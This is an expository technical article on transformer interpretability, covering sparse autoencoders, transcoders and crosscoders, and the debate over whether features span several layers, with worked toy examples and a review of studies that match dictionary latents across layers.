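# Transformer features that span several layers, and the case against single-layer dictionaries

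## Layers, features and sparse dictionaries

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that convert each token of input (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector step by step until the network can predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these intermediate vectors, called activations, to learn what they represent and how one layer computes the next. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, an auxiliary model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a Polish surname. They have mostly trained these dictionaries one layer at a time, but some now doubt that a single layer is the right unit,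 because a network can carry one property through many layers or use several layers to compute it.

### The residual stream

Every transformer layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text: at each token it gathers a weighted mixture of what the network holds at that token and at the tokens before it. The second, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that usually leads into a much wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate there (these coordinates are the MLP's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it received. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector at one token after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the vector halfway through that layer. In these symbols, the update that Barez, Wu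 and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write down is

$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell).$$

The attention term also takes in the vectors at earlier tokens, which the notation hides. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(m_k)\Big),$$

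where $h_0$ is the embedding, the token's vector before any layer has acted on it. The vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything that the sublayers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and they say that a sublayer "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer. For a fixed input, analysts can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

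Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in another survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that because the residual stream is a sum, a direction that layer 3 writes stays in it until a later sublayer adds a vector that cancels it. Layer 20 can use that direction directly, even if no layer in between did anything to it. But a deep model makes many such additions, and they all share the same fixed number of dimensions.

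### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents or computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to make this definition precise: any function of the input, any property that a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. They also assumed, as most of the field does, that a network stores a feature as a direction. An activation is then approximately $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that depend on nonlinear transformations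 or extend over several interacting subspaces.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for $d$ mutually perpendicular directions and no more. A network that represents more features than that must let their directions overlap, and this is superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, and stores red as $(1, 0)$, green as $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue as $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. The directions lie 120 degrees apart, which is as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be, and the dot product of any two is $-1/2$. A simple readout takes the dot product of the stored vector with each of the three directions and replaces negative results with zero (an operation that goes by the name of ReLU). It gives these results:

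| Strength of red, green, blue | Stored vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single colour exactly, whatever its strength. It returns two equally strong colours at half strength, though it still picks out the right two, and it misses a weak green beside a strong red entirely. In the last row, white has the same stored vector as black, so no readout could tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the two-dimensional vector uniquely determines the colour as long as at most two of the three features are active. A better readout could therefore still recover the missing green in the third row.

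Superposition is useful when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, meaning present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct. It usually consists of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even though the network has at least as many neurons as features.

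### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If features overlap in this way, inspecting neurons one at a time will not reveal them. In the residual stream there is not even a natural set of neurons to inspect, because no operation there singles out one coordinate axis over another. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions from data. A researcher picks one place in the network, collects activations $h$ from it over a large body of text, and trains an encoder and a decoder:

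$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ is usually several times longer than $h$, and its entries are the latents. Each latent has one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as its direction in activation space. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, together with a constant offset. Training minimises

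$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers want to keep the number of latents active on a token small, and they call its average over a dataset L0. They penalise the sum instead because the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would give gradient descent no signal. Training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents by shrinking their values and lengthening the decoder columns to match, so researchers typically fix the columns at length one. The penalty still biases the latents' values downward, and several later designs limit the count more directly, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

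This objective uses activations from only one site. It has no term for what later layers do with those activations or for any other dictionary, so two SAEs at adjacent layers are usually trained separately.

A latent is a unit of the dictionary, while a feature belongs to the network and would exist even if nobody had trained a dictionary on it. Researchers have to establish whether a given latent matches a feature. One feature may be spread over several latents, and one latent may mix several features. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so that number is weak evidence of how many features there are. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

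Papers use "feature" and "latent" inconsistently. Shi and colleagues reserve "latent" for the dictionary's units. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, but they also call the entries of an SAE's dictionary features. The claim that "a feature appears at layers 5 to 15" may therefore be about the network or only about a trained dictionary.

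### Per-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how an MLP produced it, which anyone tracing a computation needs to know. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose one latent before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and an experiment on a single sentence shows that it helps activate some latent after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether a latent for English surnames would also activate the later one, or whether the Polish latent is sometimes active when the later one is not. SAEs give no general answer, because the path between the two latents runs through a very large number of neurons and its strength changes with the input.

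Their remedy is the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes the same input as the MLP of its layer and learns to predict that MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, m_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(m_\ell) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

with the loss

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell) - \mathrm{TC}(m_\ell)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

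The formulas are those of the SAE except for the target. An SAE has to reproduce its own input, whereas a PLT has to reproduce what the MLP makes of that input. The result is in effect a substitute MLP, much wider than the original, with only a few units active on any token. Since the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one PLT to latent $j$ in a later one, at the same token, is

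$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for latent $i$ and $e_j$ is the row of the later $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ for latent $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights, and it describes the connection for all inputs together. Shi and colleagues attach two cautions. The fixed number is a property of the transcoders, so it describes the network only as far as they imitate the MLPs well. The formula also omits the threshold of latent $j$, and therefore cannot show by itself that latent $i$ makes latent $j$ fire.

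Results differ on how well transcoders imitate MLPs compared with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small and two models of the open Pythia family, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. They also examined 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of a Pythia model, without knowing which dictionary each came from, and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. The gap is too small to rank the two methods. The Gemma Scope team reported worse fidelity for transcoders than for SAEs on MLP outputs at all six layers it compared in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Shi and colleagues mention tuning of the training recipe as a possible reason for the disagreement.

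A PLT always needs the input and output of an MLP, while an SAE can be trained on any activation. Researchers mainly train SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, which Barez and colleagues describe as the least studied of the three. The site determines which features a dictionary has to represent. The residual stream after layer 12 contains everything the first twelve layers wrote and did not cancel, so an SAE there must represent a feature from layer 3 again, even if an SAE at layer 4 already represents it. The MLP output at layer 12 contains only what that MLP adds, so an SAE or PLT there omits the layer 3 feature unless the MLP strengthens it, in which case the dictionary represents only layer 12's contribution to the feature.

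### The dispute over single layers

Dictionaries trained layer by layer can yield near-copies of the same latent at successive layers, or latents that seem to capture only part of something, and researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network itself spreads its features over layers. Many features persist in the residual stream, and some may be in cross-layer superposition, which means that several layers compute them jointly and no single layer holds them cleanly. A dictionary that covers one layer would then capture such features only partially, however well it was trained. The remedy would be a dictionary that spans layers, such as a crosscoder, whose latents read from or write to several layers, or a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents help predict the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The other explanation is that the training method is still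 immature, and its objective produces bad units even where layers play no part. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features at a single site, and no superposition, in which the sparsity penalty falls when a latent stays inactive on inputs that contain its feature. They also observe that cross-layer structure does not by itself make a single-layer dictionary reconstruct activations badly. Both explanations may hold for the same dictionary, but they imply different results for dictionaries that span layers. If the network's layout is the cause, duplicates and fragments should largely disappear, and the latents should follow the network's own steps more closely. If the method is the cause, the same defects should reappear.

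## Four ways a feature can occupy several layers

A feature can be present at many layers because one layer wrote it and no later layer cancelled it, because later layers strengthen it, because later layers rewrite it along another direction, or because several layers compute it together. The phrase "smeared across layers" covers all four, but only the last is cross-layer superposition. Each has a different effect on a dictionary trained at one layer.

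### Persistence, amplification and drift

A feature can persist across layers without further computation, because the residual stream keeps whatever later sublayers don't cancel. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream at five successive layers. The MLPs at the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is in the stream from the third layer through the fifth. A separate SAE at each layer would yield 13 latents for these three features, five for each of the first two and three for the last. In a causal graph of these latents, most of the arrows would only link a latent to its copy at the next layer.

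In amplification, a later layer reads a feature from the stream and writes more of it in the same direction. If the stream holds a feature as the vector $w$ and layer 6 adds $0.5w$ in response, the stream then holds $1.5w$. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found an apparent case in *Circuit Tracing* when they traced how latents activated one another on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each helping to activate the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with latents at layer 1. This shorter description hid an interaction that the per-layer transcoders showed, in which the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforced each other. Denmark is a different feature from Copenhagen, so amplification and the computation of new features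 can alternate within one stretch of layers.

Drift is a change in a feature's direction between layers. Suppose the stream holds a feature as $(1, 0)$, and an MLP adds $(0, 1)$ whenever it detects that component. The stream then holds $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.4 times as long and points 45 degrees away, but is present on exactly the same inputs. This counts as one feature only if researchers identify features by the inputs on which they are active. Lindsey and colleagues do so, and contrast their approach with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers. Yun and colleagues in effect counted a feature as the same only if its direction stayed the same. The choice matters in practice because crosscoder latents often change direction between layers.

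### Joint computation

In the cases so far a single layer could have computed the feature, and later layers only kept, strengthened or rewrote it. Several layers can also share the original computation. Let $x$ be the vector that enters two consecutive MLPs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and leave out the attention sublayer between them. The stream after both is

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

Each MLP has the form $f_i(x) = W^i_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^i_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_i)$, so the output of the first can affect the second only through the product $W^2_{\mathrm{in}} f_1(x)$. If that product is zero, the expression equals $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ exactly, and

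$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) = \begin{bmatrix} W^1_{\mathrm{out}} & W^2_{\mathrm{out}} \end{bmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} W^1_{\mathrm{in}} \\ W^2_{\mathrm{in}} \end{bmatrix} x + \begin{bmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

This is the formula for a single MLP that has the neurons of both. The two layers act in parallel even though one comes after the other. If the product is small but not zero, the approximation is still good, because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs:

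$$\big\| f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) - f_2(x) \big\| \;\le\; \|W^2_{\mathrm{out}}\| \, \|W^2_{\mathrm{in}} f_1(x)\|,$$

where $\|W^2_{\mathrm{out}}\|$ is the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe two transformer layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection, through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. Two layers can compute a feature nearly in parallel even if the layers as a whole are not parallel. The neurons in the second MLP that help compute the feature must respond little to the first MLP's output, but other neurons in the second MLP may depend on it heavily. Exact independence is unlikely in a real transformer, since layer normalisation rescales the second MLP's input by an amount that depends on everything in the stream, including $f_1(x)$.

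Most of a network's computations may need fewer layers than it has, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that splitting a computation across layers may be quite natural in that case. Detecting that two properties are both present, for example, takes one nonlinear step, which one MLP can supply. But each MLP has a fixed number of neurons, which every computation at that depth must share. If the result is not needed until layer 10, the network loses little by using some neurons from layer 5 and some from layer 6.

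Small trained networks do split computations like this. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network with a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. It was trained to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs, so there were twice as many functions as neurons, and each function needed only one nonlinear step. The researchers scored each neuron's role in function $i$ by multiplying how strongly it reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$. Individual functions had high-scoring neurons in both MLPs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) extends the experiment to 51 neurons in three MLPs and 102 functions. The main aim of both papers was to split a network's weights into one component per function. The components they recovered also spanned layers, though more of them mixed two functions in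 the two-layer network than in a one-layer version.

These experiments show that gradient descent can spread a one-step function over layers when neurons are scarce. They are weaker evidence that the layers work independently, because the score combines the two MLPs' weights as if they formed one wide layer and leaves out any path from the first into the second. The experiments may also not show superposition in the strict sense. The researchers suspected that the network's solution depends less on input sparsity than superposition does, but they could not settle the matter and called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

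"Cross-layer superposition" also has a looser meaning. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term to mean that a few latents, active at the same time at several layers, encode one meaningful concept. Taken literally, this definition would include a feature that one layer writes and SAEs at five layers each represent again, even though that feature persists across layers without being computed jointly by them.

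In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues reported that they had found no published bound on the number of features that several layers can carry jointly. Adding up the widths of the layers would not give one. Two successive residual-stream vectors of width $d$ contain $2d$ numbers, but the second vector includes the first, and the next layer can read only the second. Shi and colleagues argue that a bound would have to specify whether the decoder receives the activations of several layers at once or only the state that the network passes on, and account for the dependence between layers. The parallel-branches argument also suggests that joint computation might raise the number of features a network can compute without raising the number it can store, because two MLPs can pool their neurons but write into the same $d$ dimensions.

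Later theoretical work still analyses single layers. *The Ball and the Box* (October 2026) considers a layer of fixed width $d$ in which $k$ features are active at a time. When $d$ is large enough relative to $k \log k$, the number of features the layer can support grows exponentially with $d/k$. For conjunctions, features that are active when several others are, the choice of one bias can reduce that number from $m$ to $m^{1/4}$, such as from a hundred million to a hundred. Extending the analysis across layers would first require choosing a quantity to replace $d$. If features that seem to span layers are mostly produced at one layer and amplified later, as Shi and colleagues consider possible, the single-layer bounds may already describe the relevant bottleneck.

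### What a split computation looks like to a dictionary

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no trained model. Suppose the stream at each token contains four cues, each equal to 1 or 0: whether the previous token is "Michael" ($M$) or "New" ($N$), and whether the current token is "Jordan" ($J$) or "York" ($Y$). From these the network computes two features, the basketball player and the city, and stores them in two fresh coordinates of the stream. One neuron in the first MLP takes part:

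$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(M + J + N + Y - 1), \quad \text{which writes } n_1 \cdot (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Two neurons in the second MLP take part:

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(M + J - N - Y - 1), \quad \text{which writes } n_2 \cdot (0.5,\ -0.5),$$

$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(N + Y - M - J - 1), \quad \text{which writes } n_3 \cdot (-0.5,\ 0.5).$$

All three neurons read only the cues, so the second MLP does not use anything the first one wrote. The results, in the order (player, city), are:

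| Text | First MLP writes | Second MLP writes | Sum in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Smith | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Michael Jordan | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| New York | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Michael York | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

On "Michael Jordan", each MLP writes half of the player feature and half a unit of interference along the city coordinate. The interference has opposite signs in the two layers, so it cancels. On "Michael York", an actor's name, the network wrongly represents both the player and the city at half strength, an error that might persist through training because the combination is rare. Two neurons in a single layer could compute both features more efficiently, so the example is not evidence that spreading features across layers is efficient.

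An SAE on the first MLP's output receives the same vector for "Michael Jordan" and "New York", so it naturally learns one latent that is active on both and looks polysemantic. A PLT could separate them because it reads the MLP's input, where the cues are distinct, but it would need two latents that write identical vectors. Its training objective does not favour that solution, since a single merged latent is just as sparse, takes up one unit of the dictionary instead of two, and also gets "Michael York" right. At the second MLP, a dictionary could learn one latent for each name, active on the right text but with a misleading direction. The player's latent would write $(0.5, -0.5)$, and a researcher who looked only at that layer might conclude that it partly serves to suppress New York. Together with the merged latent, these two reconstruct both MLP outputs perfectly, yet none of the three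 has the direction of either feature. A latent that could write to both MLP outputs would represent the player once, with $(0.5, 0.5)$ at one layer and $(0.5, -0.5)$ at the next.

An SAE has an easier task on the residual stream after the second MLP. The player and the city have perpendicular directions there and a clean signal on every common input, so one latent for each is enough. If the two features persist into later layers that have their own SAEs, those SAEs learn them again. Joint computation therefore produces fragments in dictionaries of MLP outputs and, once the layers have finished, duplicates in dictionaries of the residual stream.

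### Telling joint computation from a multi-step circuit

In a multi-step circuit, a later layer transforms an intermediate feature produced by an earlier layer. For example, an MLP might detect "Michael Jordan", and a later MLP might read that feature and write "basketball". These are two features computed in order, and the second would disappear if $f_1(x)$ were dropped from the input of $f_2$. Persistence, amplification, drift and joint computation each involve only one feature. The distinction matters because a dictionary that spans layers may merge the two steps into one, as a cross-layer transcoder does when trained on a small hand-built Boolean network.

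A feature's growth over successive layers does not show which of these is happening. Many crosscoder latents write to several layers, with a strength that rises and falls gradually. Lindsey and colleagues consider this consistent with cross-layer superposition, but they note that one layer could also produce the feature on its own and the next could amplify it. They call for circuit analysis to decide between these explanations.

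One way to test whether a later MLP depends on an earlier one is to cut the connection between them. This leaves $f_1(x)$ in the residual stream for the rest of the network but removes it from the later MLP's input, so that MLP computes $f_2(x)$ instead of $f_2(x + f_1(x))$. In the illustration above, this changes nothing, and the player feature remains $(1, 0)$. Removing the first MLP altogether is a worse test because it would leave $(0.5, -0.5)$, suggesting that the second MLP depended on the first when only the sum of their outputs did. In the basketball circuit, cutting the connection removes "basketball", so the later MLP does depend on the earlier one.

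If the later layer's contribution barely changes, that layer can produce it without the earlier layer, as joint computation requires. The researcher still has to show that the two contributions belong to the same feature, for instance by checking whether their sum tracks the feature more cleanly than either one alone. If the later contribution disappears, the layers work in series. They could be a multi-step circuit or simple amplification, since an amplifying layer also responds to what an earlier layer wrote.

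Comparing directions helps with the remaining cases. If the later layer writes along the same direction as the earlier one, it is probably amplifying the feature. If the earlier layer's output lies in a different subspace, meaning along directions nearly perpendicular to what the later layer writes, it may be an intermediate feature that the later layer turns into something new. The two tests together predict the following:

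| | Later layer's contribution after the cut | Later layer's direction compared with the earlier one's |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | None before or after | Nothing to compare |
| Amplification | Shrinks or disappears | Same |
| Drift | Shrinks or disappears | Different |
| Joint computation | Nearly unchanged | Same or different |
| Multi-step circuit | Disappears or changes | Usually different |

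Drift and multi-step circuits have the same pattern in the table. Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of the same latents before and after an MLP, and their results suggest that the two would often be confused. The directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly and with much variation, and the researchers concluded that MLPs seem to relay many features along a different axis without nonlinear modification. A test based on direction alone would misclassify such relays as new computation. It would also misclassify the illustration, where the two MLPs write the perpendicular vectors $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ on "Michael Jordan", although neither layer uses the other's output. Comparing each layer's vector with the summed feature is safer, and here gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 for both layers. A direction test can also mistake new computation for the same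 feature, because superposition lets distinct features overlap, and an intermediate feature may happen to lie close to the final one.

Researchers can distinguish drift from a multi-step circuit by comparing which inputs activate the features in each layer. A relayed feature is active on the same inputs in the earlier and later layers. In a circuit from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", the "basketball" feature should also be active on texts about other players, where the "Michael Jordan" feature is inactive. This test requires enough varied text, because activations cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data.

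Cutting a connection has difficulties of its own in a real model:

- Every MLP writes many features at once. Removing its whole output from a later layer's input will almost always change something, so the researcher has to remove only the part that carries the feature under study. That requires a direction, which usually comes from a dictionary whose accuracy is in doubt.
- The later layer receives an input unlike any it met in training, and a broken computation may be a reaction to that. Substituting the average of the removed part, or its value on another text, reduces the problem without eliminating it.
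- Between layers 3 and 12, the influence of layer 3 can also travel through attention and through the MLPs in between. A cut that removes only the direct contribution leaves these routes open.

The test should also measure the later layer's own contribution, since the model's final output may not change even when a connection matters. Ameisen and colleagues often observed several mechanisms working together in parallel, and they caution that a mechanism may be important without being strictly necessary for the output. Researchers also can't safely make the cut in a transcoder-based replacement instead of the network itself. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in a model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

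## What single-layer dictionaries show when compared across layers

Researchers who train a separate SAE at every layer can end up describing one feature many times. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic devised a hypothetical network in which single-layer SAEs need 13 latents to represent three features. Only four of the 14 arrows in the resulting causal graph represent computation, and two would be enough with one latent per feature. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) lists redundancy among the drawbacks of layer-by-layer SAEs, along with the resources needed to train them and the difficulty of knowing which layer's SAE to use for a given input.

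Estimates of how common the copies are in real networks depend on whether researchers match latents by decoder direction or by the tokens on which they are active. The two criteria agree as long as a feature keeps its direction. They can disagree if a feature is active on the same thousand tokens at layers 5, 6 and 7, but its direction turns by 45 degrees at each step, always in the same plane. Matching by activity then gives one feature that lasts three layers, while matching by direction with a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.9 gives three separate features. With a cutoff of 0.7, layer 5 matches layer 6 and layer 6 matches layer 7, but layers 5 and 7 don't match each other because their similarity is zero.

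### One dictionary for the vectors of every layer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, built the direction criterion into the dictionary. They fitted a single sparse dictionary to the pooled vectors from all layers of BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, so each latent has the same direction throughout the network. For every latent and layer, they averaged the 1,000 largest activations and plotted the result against depth. The curves were fairly smooth: latents that peaked early faded slowly over the remaining layers, and those that peaked late grew gradually from the early layers. Yun and colleagues concluded that the network carries a strong early feature all the way to the end. The curves are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the 1,000 tokens are selected anew at each layer, and a latent could have a smooth curve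 even if different tokens activated it at different depths.

One latent responds to the word "left". At layer 0 its strongest activations include every sense of the word, at layer 2 most have the sense "departed", and at layer 4 all do. There, a simple classifier using only this latent's activation could distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another latent comes to respond to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layers 4 and 6, brackets and numbers were enough to activate it, and none of the 200 contexts that activated it most strongly contained a conversion. The share that did was 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. If features are identified by direction, each of these latents is one feature that persists across layers, but if they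 are identified by activity, the "left" latent is a different feature at layer 4 than at layer 0.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* extends this approach to newer models. It trains an SAE on the residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each as a separate example. A token in a 12-layer model therefore supplies 12 examples, and a latent may be active on some and inactive on others. The researchers expected a latent to switch on at one layer and stay on, since the stream is a running sum. Most latents were active at several layers over ten million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt.

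To measure the difference, they treated the layer number as a random variable for each latent and token, with probability proportional to the latent's activation at each layer, and computed its variance. A latent that is equally active at layers 4 to 8 on every token has a variance of 2, both on each token and over all tokens together. A latent that is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens, and only at layer 8 on the other half, has a variance of 0 on each token but 4 over all of them. The trained latents were much more like the second kind. Their variance on a single token was about 1 to 10% of their variance over all tokens, though the abstract gives the gap as about two orders of magnitude, which fits only the lower end of that range. The variance over all tokens was also large, at 54 to 88% of the total for all latents pooled, and it broadly rose with model size.

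This could be evidence against persistence, since the latent is active at only one layer for a given token, but the same result would follow if the feature stayed in the stream and changed direction, so that a different latent represented it at the next layer. The whole vectors at adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models, which suggests that much of the information does stay. To test for drift, the Bristol researchers first translated each layer's vectors with a "tuned lens", a linear map plus a constant that approximately converts them into the form used at the last layer. If all features changed direction together, this should have kept latents active across more layers. The activations on single tokens did spread over more layers, relative to each latent's overall spread. The spread over all tokens fell, to between 37 and 41% of the total, and the researchers judged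 the picture to be unchanged. This doesn't rule out drift, because the lens is fitted to predict the model's output and need not line up individual features. The researchers named drift as a significant obstacle.

They also checked whether the shared dictionary contained copies, such as one latent for a feature at layer 3 and another for the same feature at layer 9. The cosine similarities between latents were close to those between random vectors, with slightly more high values. For comparison, they planted noisy copies among random vectors, which produced a second peak near 0.5. The real latents had no such peak. But the check can only find copies that point in similar directions, so it would miss copies of a feature whose direction drifts across layers.

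### Matching dictionaries trained separately

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for correspondences between existing SAEs, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2, with about 16,000 latents at each layer. They paired every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another, choosing the pairs that minimized the total squared difference between their weights. This requires only the weights, not text. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer with depth, but the decoder columns all have the same length, so they first multiplied each column by its latent's activation threshold, which improved the matches.

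A language model then compared published descriptions of the paired latents and labelled them the same, possibly the same or different. Balagansky and colleagues found that, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs were labelled "same". They attributed this mainly to the dictionaries, because L0 varied widely among the early SAEs, from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better, so part of the apparent turnover in early layers came from a training setting.

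They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded an activation with one layer's SAE, replaced each latent with its partner at the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onward, this reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. But in those layers it did no better than reconstructing the original activation with its own layer's SAE and passing that on, so the test mainly shows that one layer changes the residual stream only a little at that depth. They acknowledge that the pairing is limited because every latent must have exactly one partner. If a general latent at one layer corresponds to two narrower ones at the next, the method can pair it with only one of them.

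Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and asked where each latent comes from. For a latent in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the closest decoder direction in each of the SAEs for the stream before that layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, they call the feature "translated", because it was already there. If the MLP or attention output has one too, the feature is "processed", and if only the MLP or attention output has one, it is "newborn". Some latents have no close match in any of the three. Repeating this for successive layers yields a "flow graph" for a feature.

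To check the matches, they recorded which of these predecessors were active at the same time as the latent in samples of web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code. The latents' origins were least clear in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable from 6 to 15. After layer 18, the share of latents with only an MLP predecessor fell and the share with only a residual stream predecessor rose, which suggests that late layers introduce fewer features. But some of the "newborn" latents may be old features, since a feature that an MLP passes on in a different direction would have a close match in the MLP output but none in the earlier residual stream.

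Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched latents by their activations, after early results from comparing decoder directions were unpromising. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and its 12 residual-stream SAEs, each with 24,576 latents, and correlated the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about six billion pairs. They counted a latent as passing through to the next layer if its correlation with some latent there was at least 0.95. One chain of latents for panic ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of all latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers up to 80% did.

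That contradicts the results for Gemma 2, where latents were easier to match in later layers. The studies differ in model, criterion and cutoff, so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement. The strict cutoff probably matters, since a latent whose best partner correlates with it at 0.9 counts as having disappeared. The panic chain is also a reason to doubt comparisons of written descriptions. Its latents were active on nearly the same tokens, yet their automatic labels range from "the word 'panic'" at layer 2 to a sense of urgency or crisis at layer 4, so a judge who saw only the labels might not call them the same.

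The table shows how each method would treat two simple cases.

| | What counts as the same feature | A feature that drifts but stays on the same tokens | A direction that stays but responds to different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues; *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* | One direction in a shared dictionary | Different latents at different layers | One latent |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Similar weights, one partner each | A poor match, possibly with the wrong partner | Probably a match |
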